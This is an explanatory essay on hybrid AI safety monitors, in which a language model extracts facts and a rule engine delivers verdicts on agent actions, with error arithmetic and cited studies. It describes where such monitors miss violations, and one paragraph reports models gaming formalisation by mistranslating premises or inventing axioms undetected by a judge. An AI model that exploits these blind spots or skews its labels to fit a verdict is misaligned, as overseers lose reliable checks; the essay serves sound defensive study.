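# How extraction errors propagate when neural fact-finding feeds symbolic safety verdicts

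## What a hybrid monitor does and the two ways it can be wrong

A hybrid safety monitor is a program that checks a piece of text, or an action that an AI agent (a language model acting through software tools) is about to take, against a written policy. A neural model, usually a large language model, reads the material and decides which statements about the case are true. A rule engine, an ordinary program with fixed logic, then combines those statements into a verdict. Computer scientists call such combinations neurosymbolic, and the symbolic half is old. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) cites work from 1986, in which Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. That kind of program could derive whether a person was a citizen, but somebody had to enter the facts of the person's birth and parentage. Language models can now extract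 such facts from letters, forms and chat logs, but they sometimes get them wrong.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Before the monitor runs, a person or a language model rewrites the policy as a list of facts and a set of rules. If a language model does this, a person may review its work. A fact, or predicate, is a yes-or-no statement about the case, such as "the recipient is outside the company". A rule gives the verdict for a particular combination of facts. Once the monitor is running, the neural model, called the extractor, reads each new case and labels every fact true or false. The rule engine then applies the rules to the labels.

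Suppose a company lets its staff use an AI agent to send files to customers, suppliers and advisers. Before each message leaves, a monitor reads the file, the address and the conversation behind the request. The company's policy forbids sending personal data outside without the consent of the people concerned. As a rule, that becomes:

alarm if (the file contains personal data) AND (the recipient is outside the company) AND (no consent is on record)

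This is a violation rule, which raises an alarm only if the extractor labels every element of a forbidden pattern true. The company also has an approval rule for external releases, which lets a file go out only if the extractor labels all ten conditions on a checklist true. The requester must have the right to open the file and must have asked for its release. The recipient's firm must have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the address must belong to that firm. The file must be the final version, carry a label that permits release, and contain neither passwords nor another client's material. The message must be encrypted, and a manager must have approved the release.

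Both kinds of rule occur in working systems. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that closely resembles the consent rule. It translates a policy against publishing sensitive information into the formula ¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content), which means that the two facts must not both be true. When an agent tries to publish an access key to a public repository, a language model sets both facts to true. This makes the formula false, so the guard blocks the call.

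The JevAct system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses approval rules. A language model compiles an airline's service policy into yes-or-no questions and, for each tool that changes a booking, one logical expression over the answers. The agent may cancel a reservation only if eight answers count as yes. Among other things, the passenger must not have flown any part of the trip, must have asked for the cancellation rather than merely inquired about it, and must have confirmed the details. One of the eight answers counts as yes if any of four conditions holds: the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Separate code works out whatever follows from the booking records, such as dates and amounts, and the neural model answers the questions that depend on the conversation.

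Organisations have begun to build and try the design in other settings. Aethis, the company behind *Confidently Wrong*, is running a controlled pilot in UK immigration, where its system prepares eligibility assessments and solicitors make the decisions. *PolicyLLM* compiles an organisation's policies into decision graphs, enforces them on a language model's output and logs every decision for regulators. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services version whose rules domain experts can review.

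### Why designers split the work

A language model could read the policy and the case together and give a verdict directly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) states the main objection, which is that such model judges make violations less likely but cannot guarantee that none will happen. A rule engine is exact in the sense that the same facts always give the same verdict, even after a vendor changes the model.

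Simpson and colleagues measured such a change when they tested language models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios about spacecraft certification wrong. In April, under the same model name, it got one wrong. A company that had measured the error rate in March would have had an outdated figure within weeks, and nothing in the arrangement would have prevented the error rate from rising instead of falling. The evidence covers only a handful of scenarios and comes from a firm that builds rule engines.

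Explicit rules can also be inspected before anything runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract candidate rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, then checked each candidate mechanically against the available tools and their arguments. The check repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's candidates and 13% of the shop's. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication succeeded, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. A rule engine would have applied it literally, so no conversation could have got past authentication.

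Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, add two practical reasons. Domain experts can rewrite a definition or a rule without changing the model, and every labelled fact is saved, so a reviewer can see how the model interpreted the text.

The engine's reasoning is exact only once it has the facts. An earlier paper by Sadowski and Chudziak, *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025), applies the method to hearsay, which American evidence law defines as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A solver applies this definition without error, but a language model must first decide whether a man made a statement by smiling and nodding when an officer asked if he had punched someone. As Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PL-Guard*, the symbolic layer "can only reason from the facts it receives".

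*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that judges whether syllogisms are valid. A language model extracts the logical form of each sentence, and Z3, a widely used solver, tests the argument. In 11 cases, Z3 reasoned correctly from a misread form and so reached the wrong verdict. All 11 errors rejected a valid argument, probably because validity requires every part of the form to fit, so a misreading is far more likely to make a valid argument look invalid than the reverse. Eleven cases are few, but the pattern suggests that the downstream logic affects which kind of wrong verdict extraction errors tend to produce.

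### How one mistake leads to opposite verdicts

The extractor can miss a true fact, by labeling it false or leaving it out, or it can report a spurious fact, by labeling a false one true. The monitor as a whole can raise a false alarm, by stopping or flagging a compliant action, or it can miss a violation, by letting a violating action pass unflagged. Under violation rules, missed facts can cause missed violations and spurious facts can cause false alarms, but this pairing does not hold under approval rules.

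Say a payroll clerk asks the agent to send a spreadsheet of colleagues' bank details to an outside accountant, and no consent is on record. All three elements of the violation rule are true. But the accountant's address has a domain that resembles the company's own, and the extractor labels the recipient internal. Because the extractor missed this fact, the rule does not fire, and the monitor misses the violation and lets the agent send the spreadsheet.

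Now a salesperson asks the agent to send a customer a brochure that meets all ten release conditions. The manager approved it with the words "fine by me", but the extractor does not recognise them as approval. The monitor requires all ten conditions, so it holds the brochure back. The extractor has again labelled a true fact false, and this time the result is a false alarm.

Spurious facts can also cause either kind of error. If the extractor mistakes the founders' names on the back of the brochure for personal data that the policy protects, the violation rule fires on a harmless file. If it mistakes "I'll ask my manager tomorrow" for an approval, and the other nine conditions hold, a file goes out without approval.

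| Extraction error | Result under a violation rule | Result under an approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fact (true, labelled false) | Missed violation | False alarm |
| Spurious fact (false, labelled true) | False alarm | Missed violation |

The reversal happens because both rules join their facts with AND, so each rule reaches its conclusion only when all its facts are labeled true. Missing a true fact can therefore only block a conclusion, and labeling a false fact as true can only trigger one. A violation rule concludes "stop" and an approval rule concludes "go", so the same labeling error pushes the two verdicts in opposite directions.

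Missed and spurious facts also differ in how many are needed to produce a wrong verdict. When every fact in a rule is true, missing any one of them stops the rule from firing. For a rule to fire wrongly, the extractor must report every false condition as true. The brochure is going to an outside customer with no consent on record, so only "the file contains personal data" is false, and one spurious label triggers the alarm. For a canteen menu sent to a colleague, triggering the alarm requires two spurious labels at once. A file that fails four release conditions is released only if the extractor wrongly passes all four.

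Many extraction errors don't change the verdict. If the recipient is a colleague and the extractor gets that right, the violation rule gives the same result whether or not the extractor finds the personal data. The extractor can therefore get many facts wrong without lowering the accuracy of the verdicts.

The rule's element is "no consent is on record", but the extractor looks for a consent form. Suppose it mistakes a blank template for a signed form. The element is then labeled false when it is true, and the personal data leaves. This counts as a missed fact, even though the extractor reported a signed form that does not exist, because errors are classified by the fact as the rule states it. JevAct keeps track of this reversal by storing, with each question, whether a yes or a no signals a violation.

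Designers must also decide how to count an unclear answer. JevAct counts an answer as no only when the model puts the probability of yes at 0.05 or below, and otherwise counts it as yes. Under an approval rule, this should make missed facts rare and spurious facts common, and so produce few false alarms and many missed violations. *Think Before You Act* replayed 260 airline calls and found this pattern. The model's answers flagged 2 of the 159 good calls and 32 of the 101 bad ones. Extraction errors explain only some of the missed violations. Of the bad calls, 42 broke none of the compiled questions, because the questions encoded the airline's policy and not the particular user's request. Even a perfect extractor would therefore have flagged at most 59 bad calls.

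Computer security has long advised listing what is allowed and refusing everything else, partly because a faulty check of this kind tends to refuse, and people notice refusals. The salesperson with the blocked brochure will complain the same afternoon, whereas nobody complains about a payroll spreadsheet that left without an alarm. For a hybrid monitor, the advice is sound only to the extent that missed facts are the usual error. A spurious fact under an approval rule releases a file without an alarm, just as a missed fact under a violation rule does, and JevAct's threshold is designed to err towards spurious facts.

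### Conditional probability and independence

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of cases with B that also have A. The extractor's two error rates are conditional probabilities. The rate a is the probability that the extractor misses a fact, given that the fact is true. The rate b is the probability that it labels a fact true, given that the fact is false. An extractor with a = 0.05 misses one true fact in twenty, however rare true facts are.

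The probability that a bad call is flagged differs from the probability that a flagged call is bad. In the JevAct replay, the monitor flagged 32 of 101 bad calls (32%), and 32 of its 34 flags were on bad calls (94%). The second figure is high in large part because about two in five calls in the sample were bad. If only one call in a hundred were bad and the monitor's flag rates for good and bad calls did not change, about one flag in five would be right.

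Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(A | B) = P(A). The probability that both happen is then P(A) × P(B).

Suppose 1,000 files all break the consent rule. The extractor misses the personal data in 50 of them and the external recipient in 50, and it always labels consent correctly. If the misses are independent, it also misses the recipient in 5% of the 50 files where it missed the personal data, or 2.5 files on average. The monitor therefore fails to flag an average of 50 + 50 − 2.5 = 97.5 files, those with at least one miss. Now suppose the misses tend to share a cause, such as long email threads that bury the relevant lines, and coincide in 40 files. The extractor still misses each fact in 50 files, but it now misses the recipient in 80% of the files where it missed the personal data, and the monitor fails to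 flag only 60 files.

Overlapping errors reduced the harm here because a single miss was enough to defeat the rule. They increase it when a wrong verdict requires two errors at once. Suppose 1,000 files each fail two release conditions, and the extractor wrongly marks each condition as met in 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the monitor releases 2.5 files on average. If they coincide in 40 files, it releases 40.

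Assuming that errors are independent makes the arithmetic easy, but the assumption is doubtful for these monitors. In JevAct, one model answers all the questions about a call in a single pass over the same text, so a hard-to-read passage can affect many answers at once.

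## How single facts are extracted wrongly, and how often

A hard-to-read passage is only one reason an extractor mislabels a fact. The other reasons need different fixes, and some tend to cause missed facts while others tend to cause spurious ones.

### Kinds of extraction error

The most ordinary error is overlooking evidence. For example, an extractor might read only the first sheet of a spreadsheet, miss the employees' dates of birth on the second, and label "the file contains personal data" false. Evidence is easier to overlook when the text only implies the fact. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, used a language model to read patient notes and fill in the inputs of medical calculators. One note mentioned atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, without stating that the patient had high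 cholesterol, and the model labelled that risk factor absent. The file monitor faces the same difficulty with a column of sick-leave codes, because only a reader who knows the coding system can tell that "F32" means depression.

An extractor can also invent a fact, such as that the recipient's firm has signed a confidentiality agreement when the material contains no such agreement. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested language models on translating legal text into logic and found invented axioms, such as obligations that outlast a contract. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a model trained on old damage reports that inserted phrases typical of such reports into cases where they were false. If extractors tend to invent facts that are usually true, approval rules are particularly vulnerable, because most of their conditions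 hold for most files.

Sometimes the extractor applies real evidence to the wrong person or object. For example, a manager wrote "approved" about last week's draft, and the extractor attaches the approval to today's file. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) points to the same problem in patient notes that describe several hospital visits, where the extractor must take each value from the right admission. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists swapped roles as a type of mistranslation. In the file monitor, that error would turn "Anna may open Ben's file" into "Ben may open Anna's file".

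Extractors can also misread numbers and dates. A confidentiality agreement that runs until 03/04/2026 expires on 3 April in British format but on 4 March in American format, so a file sent on 20 March is covered only under the British reading. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists similar errors in medical calculations, such as taking yesterday's blood value for today's or confusing units. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that avoids part of the problem by using ordinary code to read dates and prices already in structured fields. The language model answers only the remaining questions.

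An ambiguous definition can produce an error even when the extractor has read the file correctly. The policy's author may not regard a work telephone number as personal data, while the extractor does. *Plant Memory* (2026) reports a case from a system that builds failure histories from factory maintenance orders. A language model took the work type "Preventive" literally and classed real wear failures as planned work. When the designers let the model override their hand-written rules, 99 failure events disappeared, and accuracy on 28 diagnostic questions fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The orders were synthetic, and the drop amounts to only two questions, but the error was systematic. Clearer definitions can reduce errors of this sort. When Zhong and colleagues removed the field definitions and worked examples from the extraction prompt, correct answers fell from 86.7% to 79.2%.

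The list of facts may be incomplete. If the company must not send files to firms under sanctions, but nobody put "the recipient is under sanctions" on the list, the system can't apply that rule, even if it extracts every listed fact correctly. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tools against explicit rules, acknowledges that a missing exception or an incomplete fact can lead to a wrong decision. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of their monitor's remaining errors to choosing and extracting the facts, but they don't report how many came from each step.

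Finally, the extractor may return something the engine cannot use, such as "probably" where the format requires true or false. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating problems into solver programs, follows the usual practice of measuring separately how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer. Yu and colleagues found nine candidate rules that tied a fact to an input the tool did not accept, so the fact could never have received a meaningful value and the rule would have blocked the tool permanently. A program can easily detect format errors, but a format check will not catch an invented fact, such as a nonexistent confidentiality agreement, that is correctly formatted.

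### When a fact has no value

An engine needs a convention for facts that the extractor leaves blank. Under the closed-world assumption, which most databases use, anything not stated to be true counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, it counts as unknown. Sadowski and Chudziak, whose reasoner makes the open-world assumption, point out that the choice doesn't affect a rule that only joins positive conditions with AND. Such a rule doesn't fire if any condition is false or unknown.

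The choice matters when a rule requires something to be absent. The table shows the result when one condition has no value and all the others hold.

| Condition with no value | Closed-world assumption | Open-world assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rule: "the file contains personal data" | No alarm; possible missed violation | No alarm; possible missed violation |
| Violation rule: "no consent is on record" | Alarm; possible false alarm | No alarm; possible missed violation |
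| Approval rule: "a manager has approved" | File held; possible false alarm | File held; possible false alarm |
| Approval rule: "the file contains no passwords" | File released; possible missed violation | File held; possible false alarm |

The closed-world assumption is more cautious about consent and the open-world assumption is more cautious about passwords, so a designer may want to choose between them fact by fact. Zhong and colleagues do something like this by requiring their extractor to return a blank for a missing measurement, but "false" for a yes-or-no criterion that the note does not support. The extractor can therefore easily record "false" for high cholesterol when the note never names it.

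In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use a language model as a verifier that reads an airline agent's conversation with a customer and marks each requirement for a booking change as met or not met. They then withheld the conversation but left the policy and the other records. None of the 104 runs in which the agent should have made a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the verifier had the conversation. In runs where the agent should have refused, the success rate changed little, from 95.8% to 99.0%. The missing evidence thus caused harm through false alarms. Although the model itself gives the verdict here, the result matches the table's prediction for a positive condition in an approval rule.

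A requirement can also be irrelevant to a case rather than unmet. One version of the verifier, which had only a checklist and had to block a call if any item was unmet, blocked 60.1% of calls. The standard version also had the full policy text and could mark items as not applicable. It blocked 44.1% of calls and refused just as reliably when refusal was correct.

### Why each fact needs two error rates

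A single accuracy figure mixes missed and spurious facts in proportions that depend on how common the fact is. If a fact is true in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = 1 − [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 files contain personal data. Extractor X labels every file clean, so it mislabels 50 files and is 95% accurate, with a = 1 and b = 0. Extractor Y misses 2 of the 50 and reports personal data in 48 of the 950 clean files. It also mislabels 50 files and is 95% accurate, but with a = 0.04 and b ≈ 0.05. With X, the violation rule can never fire. With Y, the monitor catches nearly every violation and raises some false alarms. In a department where half the files contain personal data, X would be 50% accurate and Y still about 95%, although neither extractor has changed.

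In their 2025 hearsay study, Sadowski and Chudziak tested GPT-4o mini with two sets of questions. The plain set covered only the facts in the rule, and the longer set added opposites, called complementary predicates, such as "the statement was made in court" beside "the statement was made out of court". The published precision and recall imply that, with the plain set, the system missed 2 of the 41 hearsay items and wrongly reported hearsay in 31 of the 53 others. With the longer set, it missed 18 and wrongly reported 6. Accuracy rose from 65% to 74%, but in a monitor with a violation rule, the same change would have multiplied the missed violations by nine. These are errors in the verdict, but the solver is deterministic, so the shift presumably began with the labels.

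The two rates also differ from fact to fact. Zhong and colleagues' system did best on calculators that need physical measurements and laboratory values, which notes usually state outright, and had more trouble with implied illnesses and the timing of symptoms. In the file monitor, "the message is encrypted" is probably easy to extract and "the requester has asked for the release" harder. An average over all ten release conditions would hide a high error rate on one of them. Few studies report both rates for each fact. Zhong and colleagues break their matching rate down by category of calculator, but not by single field or into missed and spurious facts. Sadowski and Chudziak score only verdicts. A company would therefore have to measure a and b for each fact on its own labelled cases.

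### What the rule engine adds to extraction

In January 2026, Sadowski and Chudziak published a larger test of the hybrid design. It covered eleven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three tasks with 94 test items each. The models had to decide whether evidence was hearsay, whether a scientific abstract applied a method to a task or merely mentioned both, and whether a statement about eligibility followed from a clinical trial's criteria.

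The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds). In few-shot prompting, the model sees a few solved examples and answers directly. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons step by step first. These are the averages over all 33 combinations of model and task:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
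|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 85.3% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 85.7% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Extracted facts, rule engine | 79.4% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| Extracted facts and opposites, rule engine | 81.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Extracted facts, verdict by the model | 77.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% |

The hybrid beat few-shot prompting by 4.6 points, and the gain came entirely from recall. With violation rules, it would catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. Stronger models benefited more. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 10.8 points over few-shot prompting, but the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 6.1, probably because it was worse at extracting the facts.

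When the model bypassed the engine and drew its own conclusion from the facts it had extracted, the score fell by 9.7 points, which was worse than not listing facts at all. This happened even though the rules were simple, with three to five conditions joined by AND. The loss was 19.9 points on clinical trials and 8.5 on scientific abstracts, but the scores on hearsay barely differed (75.9% against 75.2%). The researchers infer that the difficulty on hearsay lies in extraction, and that no engine can correct those errors.

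That is plausible, but seven of the eleven models did better on hearsay without the engine. The engine's slight lead on average depends on one model, DeepSeek v3.2, whose score fell from 77.6% to 48.1% without it. Among the other ten models, bypassing the engine raises the average score by about two points. Perhaps a model that has mislabelled a fact sometimes detects that the resulting verdict makes no sense, which an engine never does. But with 94 items, a few points are only a handful of cases, and the study did not score individual facts, so it cannot settle the question.

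In the earlier study, complementary predicates raised the F1 of OpenAI's o1 model on hearsay from 0.784 to 0.929. Sadowski and Chudziak had hoped that considering both a fact and its opposite would stop models from confirming whatever the question suggested. In the new study, the pairs lowered the average by 5.0 points, and by 10.3 on clinical trials. The researchers suggest that recent models are less prone to that bias and that the extra questions create more chances for error. Precision rose by under two points while recall fell by more than ten, so under a violation rule the pairs would mainly have caused more missed violations.

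They also tested the method on a task where they expected it to fail, diagnosing a respiratory infection from symptoms. The framework extracted the symptoms correctly but scored an F1 of 0.145, against 0.979 for few-shot prompting. Several illnesses share the same symptoms, so no rule over the listed facts could tell them apart.

### How many errors a second check catches

To catch extraction errors, a designer might add a checker that compares the extractor's output with the source. Sigloch and Benzmüller measured how well this works for different types of content. Their system, HAIMEDA, drafts reports on damaged medical devices for a publicly appointed expert witness in Germany. They planted errors in real reports by swapping values, adding plausible but false statements, and deleting information. They tested each component of the checker in 100 runs.

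| Content | Method of checking | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs, before drafting | Logical rules | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Checking is easiest when the correct value is exact, as with a serial number, which either matches the source or doesn't. The checker must first find the value in the prose, though, and it finds only values that its patterns cover. False sentences are harder to detect because one can differ from a true sentence by a single word and still get a high similarity score. Omitted statements are harder still because there is no sentence to compare, so the checker has to infer the omission from a weak match with the expected content.

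These figures describe the checker, not the model that made the errors. If an extractor invented an identifier in 5% of cases and the checker caught 83% of those inventions, an invented identifier would get through in 0.85% of cases, provided that real errors resemble the planted ones. The checker also flags some correct statements. The tests included correct statements as controls, but the detection rates do not show how many of them it flagged. The study covers only one kind of report and one expert's office.

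### Facts and verdicts scored on the same cases

Scoring the extracted facts and the verdicts on the same cases shows how much of the verdict error comes from extraction. Zhong and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 1,100 patient notes and 55 calculators. GPT-5.5 wrote each calculator once as a program, and Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the task, extracted the inputs from every note. Qwen3-8B got 97.47% of the fields right, but only 86.73% of the final answers were correct.

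Extraction errors don't explain the whole gap. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a wrong field. In the other 66, every field was right and the program or its output format was at fault. One program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and converted the dose of the wrong drug. About 7% of cases had both an extraction error and a wrong answer, nearly three times the error rate for single fields. Part of the reason is that an answer depends on several fields all being right. Another part is that some fields matter more than others, and GLM-4, one of the models compared, matched a high share of fields without a corresponding gain in correct answers.

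*Plant Memory* gives a small example of this. Letting the language model fill in what the hand-written rules had left blank raised accuracy on symptoms from 59.7% to 61.1% and on repair actions from 93.0% to 95.0%, but did not change accuracy on the diagnostic questions.

When computation improves, extraction errors make up the larger share of the errors that remain. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the right formulas and let it run code to do the calculations, arithmetic errors fell by 83%, from 426 to 74, but errors in extracting values fell by only 21%, from 301 to 237. The model is old and small, so these counts are weak evidence about current systems. But a rule engine has the same limitation, since it can correct faulty reasoning but not values that were extracted wrongly.

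### Right verdicts from wrong facts

The atorvastatin patient shows that whether a missed fact changes the result can depend on the patient's other risk factors. The calculator was the HEART score, which estimates the risk of heart complications and adds two points for three or more risk factors and one point for one or two. The patient had diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, but the model missed the cholesterol, counted two factors and gave a score of 4 instead of 5. If the patient had also been a smoker, the model would still have counted three factors after missing the cholesterol, and the score would have been right.

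Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a list of contractors' addresses goes to an outside printer with the contractors' consent. The extractor misses the consent, and that error by itself would trigger the consent rule. But it also labels the printer as a colleague, so the rule doesn't fire. The monitor correctly raises no alert, but the log records two false facts as the basis for that decision.

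Such cases may be common, judging from Zhong and colleagues' figures. The 55 calculators need 328 fields in total, or about six per note. With 20 test notes for each calculator, an error rate of 2.53% means roughly 166 wrong fields, but only 80 notes had both a wrong field and a wrong answer. Either the wrong fields cluster in the same notes or many of them didn't change the answer. We can't tell which from the published error analysis, because it starts from the wrong answers. To estimate a and b, testers must also check the labels in cases where the verdict was right.

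The original scoring of Wang and colleagues' benchmark accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one. When they instead required the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the answer all to be right, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Extraction errors explain only some of the drop, because the new scoring also penalised wrong formulas and allowed less rounding. The grader was a language model, which agreed with experts about the extracted values 78.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 84.8% of the time.

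Extraction errors need not be accidental. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* describes mistranslations that help a proof to succeed. GPT-5 made up axioms while writing the proof, which comparing the stages could reveal. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises at the outset, and a language model acting as judge did not detect the error. An extractor given both the rule and the case might similarly output labels that fit the verdict it predicts. That would be a reason to give it only the questions, not the rule, though the paper studied logic problems rather than monitors.

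Hidden errors matter because the mix of cases can change. Suppose that 1,000 files contain personal data, nobody has consented, and the extractor misses the personal data in a fifth of the files, wherever they are going. It labels everything else correctly. If 900 of the files go to colleagues and 100 go outside the company, the monitor misses 20 violations, and 98% of its verdicts are right. Then the company hands its payroll to an outside firm, and 600 of the next 1,000 files go outside. With the same extractor and the same miss rate, a = 0.2, the monitor now misses 120 violations, and 88% of its verdicts are right.

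## What requiring many facts at once does to the error rates

Under the company's approval rule, a file goes out only if the extractor labels all ten release conditions true. Even an extractor that rarely mislabels a condition has ten chances to do so on every file. The verdict's error rate depends on the rates a and b, the number of facts in the rule, and how many of those facts are true in each case.

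### Four formulas

The arithmetic needs two simplifying assumptions: every fact has the same a and the same b, and errors on different facts are independent, given which facts are true. The second assumption is the more doubtful, and a later section drops it.

Start with a compliant file and an approval rule with n conditions. All n conditions are true, and the extractor labels each one correctly with probability 1 − a. The probability that it labels all of them correctly is (1 − a)^n. Otherwise at least one condition comes out false and the monitor holds the file, so the probability of a false alarm is

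1 − (1 − a)^n

Now take a file that breaks d of the n conditions. The monitor releases it only if the extractor labels each of the d broken conditions true, with probability b each time, and also labels the other n − d conditions correctly. The probability of a missed violation is

b^d × (1 − a)^(n − d)

A violation rule also joins its facts with AND, so the same two calculations apply with the verdicts swapped. If all n elements of the forbidden pattern are present, the rule flags a violation only if the extractor finds every one. If the case is harmless and only h of the n elements are present, a false alarm requires the extractor to find those h and wrongly report the other n − h.

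| Rule | Case | Wrong verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | All n conditions hold | False alarm | 1 − (1 − a)^n |
| Approval | d conditions broken | Missed violation | b^d × (1 − a)^(n − d) |
| Violation | All n elements present | Missed violation | 1 − (1 − a)^n |
| Violation | h of n elements present | False alarm | (1 − a)^h × b^(n − h) |

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, multiply error rates in the same way for a policy of treating a patient only if every diagnostic test is positive. They also assume the tests are independent given the patient's true state, and warn that real results may be correlated.

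### Long approval rules

Suppose a = b = 2%. Zhong and colleagues' extractor did slightly worse, getting about 2.5% of its medical fields wrong.

| Conditions in the rule | Compliant file held | File with one broken condition released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.7% |

With ten conditions, the monitor holds almost one compliant file in five. The fifty conditions in the last row need not belong to one rule. If an agent's task is to send five compliant files and each needs ten conditions, the monitor interrupts 63.6% of such tasks at least once. In practice, flags tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), 5% of an agent's calls were flagged. If those flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one, but only 59% did.

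Going from one condition to ten makes false alarms nine times as common, but when a violation breaks only one condition, it reduces the chance of missing it only from 2.0% to 1.7%. If the extractor mistakes "I'll ask my manager tomorrow" for an approval, labelling the other nine conditions correctly can't stop the file, because they are all true. The rate falls slightly only because the extractor sometimes also misses a true condition, such as the encryption, and the monitor holds the file for the wrong reason.

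When two medical tests look for the same disease, both should be negative in a healthy patient. If the tests are independent and each has a 2% false positive rate, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of healthy patients. Unlike these tests, the conditions on a release checklist concern different things, and a violation may involve only one of them.

Violations that break two conditions are much harder to miss. With ten conditions, the probability of missing one is 0.02² × 0.98⁸, or about 0.03%. A designer can therefore add a condition that a known kind of violation would also break. For example, a file addressed to a stranger will often fail both "the address belongs to the recipient's firm" and "the firm has signed a confidentiality agreement". An eleventh condition on an unrelated matter can still be worth adding because it stops violations the other ten don't check for, but it raises the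 false alarm rate from 18.3% to 19.9%.

In practice, facts have different error rates, so the share of compliant files the monitor holds is one minus the product of (1 − a) across all conditions, where a is each condition's miss rate. If nine conditions have a miss rate of 1% and the tenth has 20%, the monitor holds 26.9% of compliant files. Eliminating misses on the nine easy conditions would only lower that to 20%, so it makes more sense to improve the worst condition.

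### The formula against measured results

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough check of the term (1 − a)^n. It reports tests of ten language models on RoB 2, a procedure for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. An assessor answers 22 questions, ten of which apply only if earlier answers make them relevant. The researchers measured how often a model marked such a question "not applicable" exactly when its own earlier answers required this. Raising that share to the tenth power predicts how often a model will get all ten right.

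| Model | Right on each question | Predicted for all ten | Observed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88% | 89.35% | 88.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.20% | 75.3% | 77.35% |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.02% | 54.0% | 46.84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.01% | 43.5% | 41.69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.00% | 4.3% | 2.10% |

The predictions are close to the observed figures, and they show how quickly a respectable score on single questions falls when many questions are combined. But they don't establish that the errors are independent, because two effects may partly cancel. The observed figure falls below the prediction if some questions are harder than others, and rises above it if errors cluster in the same assessments. The measure is also of whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, and a model can be perfectly consistent while misreading the trial.

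### Near misses under violation rules

At a = 2%, the monitor misses 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of the files that break the three-element consent rule.

The rule's false alarm rate depends heavily on how many of the three elements a harmless file has. For the customer brochure, which has two, it is 0.98² × 0.02, or 1.9%. For the canteen menu sent to a colleague, which has only one, it is 0.04%. Each further element that is truly present multiplies this rate by (1 − a)/b, which is 49 here.

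Near misses can therefore produce most of the false alarms even when they are a small part of the traffic. Suppose that among 10,000 harmless files, 1,000 have two elements, 3,000 have one, and 6,000 have none. The first group produces about 19 false alarms, the second about one, and the third practically none, so a tenth of the files causes 94% of the false alarms. A company that tested its monitor only on files with none of the elements would conclude that false alarms are much rarer than they are in this traffic.

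Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured a similar effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads, such as an email. One of their detectors uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the tools an agent called and features of its behaviour. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks, a ratio of about three, far below 49. This detector adds up evidence instead of requiring every element, so the result supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size under a violation rule.

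### When violations are rare

The precision of the monitor's alarms, the share of them that are real, depends on how common violations are. If a share π of all actions are violations, and the monitor flags a share T of the violations and a share F of the compliant actions, then

precision = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

If 100 of 100,000 actions are violations that each break one release condition, the ten-condition monitor catches about 98 of them. It also holds 18.3% of the 99,900 compliant actions, causing about 18,300 false alarms. Only about one in 187 of its alarms is real.

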